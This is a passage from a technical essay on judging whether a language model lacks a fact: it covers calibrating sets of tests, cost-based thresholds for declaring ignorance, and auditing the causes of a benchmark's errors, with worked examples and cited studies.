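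The missing rate, how often a model declines questions whose answers it knows, strongly affects how much a refusal shows. If Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 43% of the questions whose answers it knew, a refusal would only double the odds that it lacked the fact. If GPT-4o mini declined 1% of the questions whose answers it knew, a refusal would multiply those odds by about 27. A refusal from a model that rarely declines can therefore be better evidence that the fact is absent than a refusal from a model that often declines.

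Refusals also depend on how the question is asked. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano declined most open questions about sparsely documented facts but still answered yes-or-no questions about them. More general self-reports may be even less specific to the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well, though the paper concerns behaviour, not factual knowledge.

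### Calibrating a set of tests

Evaluators usually combine several tests, such as reworded and reversed questions, a multiple-choice version, a run with thinking and a passage to complete. It is better to measure error rates for the whole set than to multiply the tests' separate rates, because the tests tend to fail on the same facts. To do this, the evaluator decides in advance what result counts as finding a fact, then runs the whole set on control facts. The share of known facts counted as found is the set's detection rate, and the share of unknown facts counted as found is its false-detection rate.

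Suppose the set of tests detects 90% of the facts a model knows and wrongly detects 5% of those it doesn't, and the prior probability that the model knows the Oasis fact is 0.7. Out of 1,000 such facts, the model knows 700, and the tests miss 70 of them. The tests also find nothing for 285 of the 300 facts it doesn't know. Every test therefore fails on 355 facts, of which the model knows 70, or about 20%. This is the same rule as for one wrong answer, applied to the whole set of tests instead of a single question.

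The table gives the probability that the model still has the fact after every test fails, if the false-detection rate is 5%.

| Prior | 70% of known facts detected | 90% detected | 99% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The false-detection rate has much less effect on these figures, though it matters more when a test succeeds. Five independent attempts, each with the 4.8% success rate found for questions about later events, would raise the rate to about 22%, which would change the 0.20 only to 0.23.

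Facts that a model can't have are fairly easy to find. Events after its release work best because they have real answers that the model could guess. Invented entities are also useful, and *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports 0% accuracy on facts about them. But a question about an invented entity has no right answer, so the evaluator has to assign one and count how often the tests appear to detect that answer. If the question is which band started at an invented club, for example, the evaluator could pick a band at random from those that started at real clubs. *SynthWorlds* (2025) offers a way to keep the comparison fair by describing the same network of facts once with real names and once with invented ones.

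Facts that a model surely has are harder to choose, because those it readily states make the detection rate look too high, just as they make the slip rate look too low. One remedy is to use a method outside the set to establish that the model has a fact. For example, the evaluator could select facts that the model can complete when given the surrounding text from the original articles, then see how many of them the question-based tests detect. The controls would still leave out facts that no method can draw out.

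Planted facts solve that problem for models that the evaluator can train, but the rate at which the tests detect known facts may be different for another model, or for facts that the training text presented differently. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, varying the biographies changed the success rate on ordinary questions by a factor of ten. Suppose the tests detect 90% of widely discussed facts but only 50% of facts learned from a single text. If the model would have learned the Oasis fact from a single text, failing every test lowers the probability that it knows the fact only from 0.7 to 0.55.

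The number of controls also limits precision. If the tests miss 10 of 100 known facts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 17.4%. The true value behind the 20% estimate in the worked case would then be between 12% and 30%.

### How low the probability has to be

At 20%, an evaluator who declares the model ignorant will be wrong about one such fact in five. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *L* be the cost of declaring the model ignorant when it has the fact, and *M* the cost of failing to declare it ignorant when it lacks the fact. If *P* is the remaining probability that the model has the fact, declaring ignorance has the lower expected cost when

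P < M / (L + M).

If wrongly deciding that the model lacks the fact is as bad as wrongly deciding that it knows it, the bar is 50%, and 20% is easily low enough to declare ignorance. The two mistakes might be equally bad for someone deciding whether to give the model a document about Manchester clubs. The bar could reasonably be higher, though, because supplying a fact the model already has wastes a little text, while leaving out one it lacks leads to wrong answers. In the worked case, declaring ignorance is the better choice as long as the first mistake is no more than about four times as bad as the second.

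A published claim that models of this size don't store such facts needs a stricter standard, since other researchers may build on it. If making a false claim would be 19 times as bad as missing a true one, the probability that the fact is stored must be below 5%. The same tests could meet that standard if a careful search of the training corpus had first lowered the prior from 0.7 to 0.3. If the model then failed every test, the probability would fall to about 4%.

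The acceptable probability that a model still knows a fact is lowest when someone relies on the fact being absent. Suppose a company wants to assure a person that its model no longer holds their home address, and a false assurance would be 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay. The probability that the model holds the address must then be below 1%. With a prior of 0.7 and the same false-detection rate, the tests would have to detect about 99.6% of known facts. To establish that with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need to run them on about 730 comparable facts that the model knows and detect every one.

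## Auditing a benchmark's errors and wording the conclusion

Suppose a model answers 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 factual questions correctly. A reader might conclude that it doesn't know the other 400 facts. Running every check on all 400 errors would take far too long, but an evaluator can examine a random sample and estimate how many of the errors have each cause. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the whole benchmark several times with the same prompts, and list the questions that the model usually gets wrong.
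2. Draw a random sample from this list.
3. Check each sampled error, starting with the cheapest checks: first the key, then the grading and format, then the model's reading of the question, and last other ways of asking for the fact.
4. Record the first cause that a check confirms. A misreading, for example, counts as confirmed only if the model answers correctly once the question is clear.
5. If every check works properly and none recovers the fact, record "no sign of the fact". If the checks conflict, or the evaluator can't finish them, record "undetermined".

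### An audit of 19,595 wrong answers

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions come with images such as spectra and microscope pictures. No model scored above 55%, and the researchers assigned a main cause to each of 19,595 wrong responses.

Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash, did the first round of labelling. They received the text of each question, the correct answer with its worked solution, and the tested models' responses. They listed the causes of each error in order, and the first became the main cause. Experts then reviewed all 19,595 labels. The most common cause was imprecise reading of an image, with a median share of 33.4% across the tested models. The second most common, at 21.5%, was letting familiar science override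 what the image showed.

These labels come from reading the responses, not from testing what would correct them. The experts also judged labels that a model had already proposed, which is easier than finding the cause independently. The scheme also has no category for a missing fact or a faulty answer key, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in knowledge. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues gave eleven models web search and gave ten of those a code interpreter as well. They attributed 340 of the resulting corrections to the model looking up a fact. So some of the original errors probably involved facts the model lacked or couldn't recall, and under the scheme these could only be labelled "other" or assigned a different cause.

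The audit also shows why an evaluator should rerun the benchmark first. It assigned causes to GPT-5.5's errors on 639 questions, but GPT-5.5 had answered 56 of these correctly in the run used for the published ranking. Han and colleagues mention two sets of GPT-5.5 results, with 461 and 477 right answers. The second set leaves exactly 639 errors, so the labels probably come from that run. If so, GPT-5.5 missed 72 questions in the ranking run that it got right in the labelled run. The two runs would then differ on 128 questions, or 11% of the benchmark, even though their scores differ by only 1.4 percentage points. Chance may not explain all of these differences, because the runs may have allowed different amounts of thinking.

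Results from the experiment with tools suggest that such changes are common. When the models had tools, 1,150 wrong answers became right and 681 right answers became wrong. The reviewers found that the tools played no substantial role in 442 of the improvements and 431 of the declines. Ordinary variation between runs would produce nearly equal numbers like these. An evaluator who reran only the errors would see the improvements and miss the declines, so it is better to rerun the right answers too.

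Before sampling, the evaluator should also set aside responses that contain no answer. In this benchmark, 774 of Claude Opus 5.5's responses were marked wrong, and 500 of those were empty refusals, so about two thirds of a random sample of its errors would have been blank.

### Drawing the sample

Checking the most suspicious questions first is a quick way to find bad answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this and reports how many of the top 50 flagged questions experts judged faulty. But such a sample will contain a far higher proportion of faulty questions than the whole benchmark, so it can't show what share of a model's errors faulty questions cause.

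Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, instead randomly sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 errors from 83 models. They found that about 44% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA, three benchmarks considered hard because of the reasoning they require, had little to do with reasoning. Many were slips in calculation or counting, or answers that left out something the question had asked for, so a benchmark's reputation is a poor guide to why models fail on it.

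### Which cause comes first

The order in which an audit checks for causes of error can change its result, because many errors show signs of several causes. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 inspect twelve models' answers to school mathematics problems in eleven languages. A program then gave each wrong answer the first error category that matched. One category was for a model that noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it, and another was for a model that began correctly and then made a mistake that spread through the later steps. Half of the wrong answers showed evidence of more than one category, so the share assigned to the dropped-detail category ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the order in which the program tried the categories.

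It makes sense to check the key first, because an error there may leave no mistake by the model to explain. In the English version of two of Beesetty's problems, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the correct share of spotted puppies is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so the correct answer to the translated question is 11%. Models that answered 11% were marked wrong. The inspecting model also labelled 27 of 32 responses to these translations as dropping a detail. Two rounds of native speakers, independently judging the same responses, applied that label to only 4 and 8 of them.

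The order of the later checks is harder to justify. If the model answers the Oasis question correctly once "in Manchester" is added, the extra words may have cleared up an ambiguity or helped the model recall the fact. The evaluator should therefore run all the checks on part of the sample, even after one has confirmed a cause, and report how much each cause's share of the errors changes when the causes are considered in a different order.

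Evaluators also need to confirm that each check changed what the model saw. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an audit meant to vary the format of multiple-choice questions. For two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of the changes reached the prompts that the scoring program built. In one case, the audit stored new option labels in a field that the program never read. An evaluator who didn't compare the prompts would have concluded that the format made no difference.

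### Agreement between reviewers

At least two people should label the sample independently, because it is harder to judge why an answer is wrong than whether it is wrong. In Beesetty's study, the first round of native speakers agreed with the inspecting model about whether an answer was right in 98% of cases, but about the dropped-detail category in only 51%, where chance alone would give 46%. The two rounds of native speakers agreed with each other in 84% of the cases that both could decide, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the same instructions as the people, including their narrower definition and their example, its agreement with the second round rose to 82%, so the original instructions had evidently caused most of the disagreement.

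A written list of causes can help experts too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, ten scientists used a list of 20 error patterns to judge answers about their own papers, and the list appeared to help them notice errors they had overlooked.

Even with clear categories, experts disagree fairly often. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 250 questions from four benchmarks on which the original graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. The reviewers blamed the question or its key in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 12. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions, and their labels matched for 71%. They mostly disagreed about whether the question or the grader was at fault, but in 22 cases (11%) they disagreed about whether the model was. A third reviewer settled all the disagreements.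 Physics problems leave more room than single facts for equivalent answers and missing assumptions, so these shares shouldn't be applied to a factual benchmark.

Reviewers also need the option to leave a cause undecided. *PetriBench* (2026) assigns no category when there is too little evidence, and had a new AI agent relabel all 2,960 of its cases without seeing the earlier labels. How often reviewers use such an option seems to depend on their instructions. In Beesetty's study, the first round of native speakers never used their "not sure" option, while the second round marked 21 of 142 cases "unclear". In the much larger audit by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, only 48 of 7,049 errors (under 1%) went into a category for cases that were hard to analyse. That share seems too low for labels that depend on reading an answer and guessing what went wrong.

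### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs a 1,000-question benchmark five times. The model gets 400 questions wrong in at least three runs, and the evaluator draws 100 of these at random. The table shows how many of the 100 errors have each first confirmed cause, along with that count multiplied by four to estimate the total among all 400.

| First confirmed cause | Errors in the sample | Estimate for all 400 |
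|---|---|---|
| Wrong key, and the model's answer was true | 6 | 24 |
| Grading or answer format | 8 | 32 |
| Misreading | 10 | 40 |
| Another question recovered the fact | 41 | 164 |
| No sign of the fact | 35 | 140 |
| Undetermined | 0 | 0 |

The 35% with no sign of the fact is only an estimate, and its 95% interval is approximately

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100),

or 26% to 44%. That is roughly 103 to 177 of the 400 errors. (The sample includes a quarter of all the errors, so a more exact calculation gives a slightly narrower range, about 108 to 172.) The smaller classes are less certain in proportion to their size. Six wrong keys in the sample are compatible with anything from about 11 to 50 in total.

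If the evaluator had left some errors undetermined, it would be best to report a range. For instance, if five of the 35 had been undetermined, the share with no sign of the fact would be 30% if none of the five belonged in that group and 35% if all of them did.

The 35 errors are still not 35 missing facts, because the tests make mistakes too. The evaluator can correct for these with the tests' detection rate *d* and false-detection rate *f*. The tests looked for the fact in 76 cases, after the evaluator had ruled out the first three causes, and found it in 41. If *r* is the share found, 41/76, then the share of these facts that the model really has is

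k = (r − f) / (d − f).

With a detection rate of 90% and a false-detection rate of 5%, *k* is about 58%. The model then lacks about 32 of the 76 facts, which scales up to 129 of the 400. If the tests detect only 70% of stored facts, the estimate falls to about 75 of the 400. The detection rate can therefore matter as much as the sample size.

### Checking the right answers

An audit that examines only errors can only raise a model's score. For the physics problems in Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reviewed the 98 questions on which every attempt had failed, but not the other 104. They removed 86 faulty questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average score, measured in separate runs, rose from 47% to 79%. Many of those questions were clearly defective, including one whose answer key contained an arithmetic mistake. But removing any 86 of the 98 failed questions, faulty or not, would have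 raised the share of questions with at least one accepted answer from 51% to 90%. A fair correction would also remove faulty questions that the model happened to get right.

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. If the invented benchmark has four options per question, a model that guesses blindly is right once for every three times it is wrong, so the 140 errors where the model showed no sign of knowing the fact would imply about 47 lucky guesses among the 600 right answers. On open questions with a guess rate of 2%, there would be only about three.

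The evaluator can look for guesses directly by applying the same tests to a random sample of right answers, such as asking the Oasis question about other clubs. Similarly, *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) uses categories of model behaviour that apply to correct answers as well as wrong ones, so that it can detect right conclusions that came from faulty reasoning.

### What the evidence allows an evaluator to say

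For the benchmark as a whole, the evaluator could write: "In a random sample of 100 of the model's 400 errors, we found no sign of the fact in 35 (95% interval 26–44%)." This claim is much narrower than "the model doesn't know 40% of the facts", and another evaluator could check it. The table gives the strongest claim about a single fact that each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
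|---|---|
| One wrong mark, and nobody has checked anything | The model was marked wrong on this item. |
| The response is right by a corrected key or after proper grading | The model answered correctly, and the mark was mistaken. |
| The key and grading are sound, and most reruns are wrong | The model usually answers this question wrongly in this format. |
| The model answers correctly once the question is clear | The model can recall the fact but probably misread the original question. |
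| Other questions, or thinking, bring out the answer more often than guessing would | The model has stored the fact but doesn't recall it reliably. |
| The model never produces the answer, but picks it from lists more often than guessing would | The model recognises the answer. |
| Only a probe that has passed its controls finds the answer | The model's activations contain information that favours the right answer. |
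| Every test fails, but nobody has tried the tests on control facts | These tests found no sign of the fact. |
| Every test fails, and results on control facts bring the probability that the model has the fact well below 50% | The model probably lacks the fact. |

The usefulness of each of these sentences depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone who asks a model the Oasis question once will get "Happy Mondays" whether the fact is missing or the model just can't recall it. Telling this person that the model has stored the fact would be true but misleading. They need to know how often the model answers such questions correctly. In the invented audit, it does so about 66% of the time, counting the 56 correct answers that were marked wrong because of bad keys and grading. If the person asks clear questions, the figure might be 70%.

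A developer who wants to improve the model also needs to know whether it has stored the facts it gets wrong. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger model or wider training data for facts that a model hasn't encoded, and changes to later training stages for facts that it has encoded but can't recall. By the audit's estimate, 140 of the errors may call for the first remedy and 164 for the second. On this measure, the model shows some sign of having up to 86% of the facts, or about 81% if 47 of its right answers were guesses.

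A company that wants to assure someone that their home address is gone from a model can't rely on a recall test, because a model that never produces the address may still pick it out of a list of similar ones.
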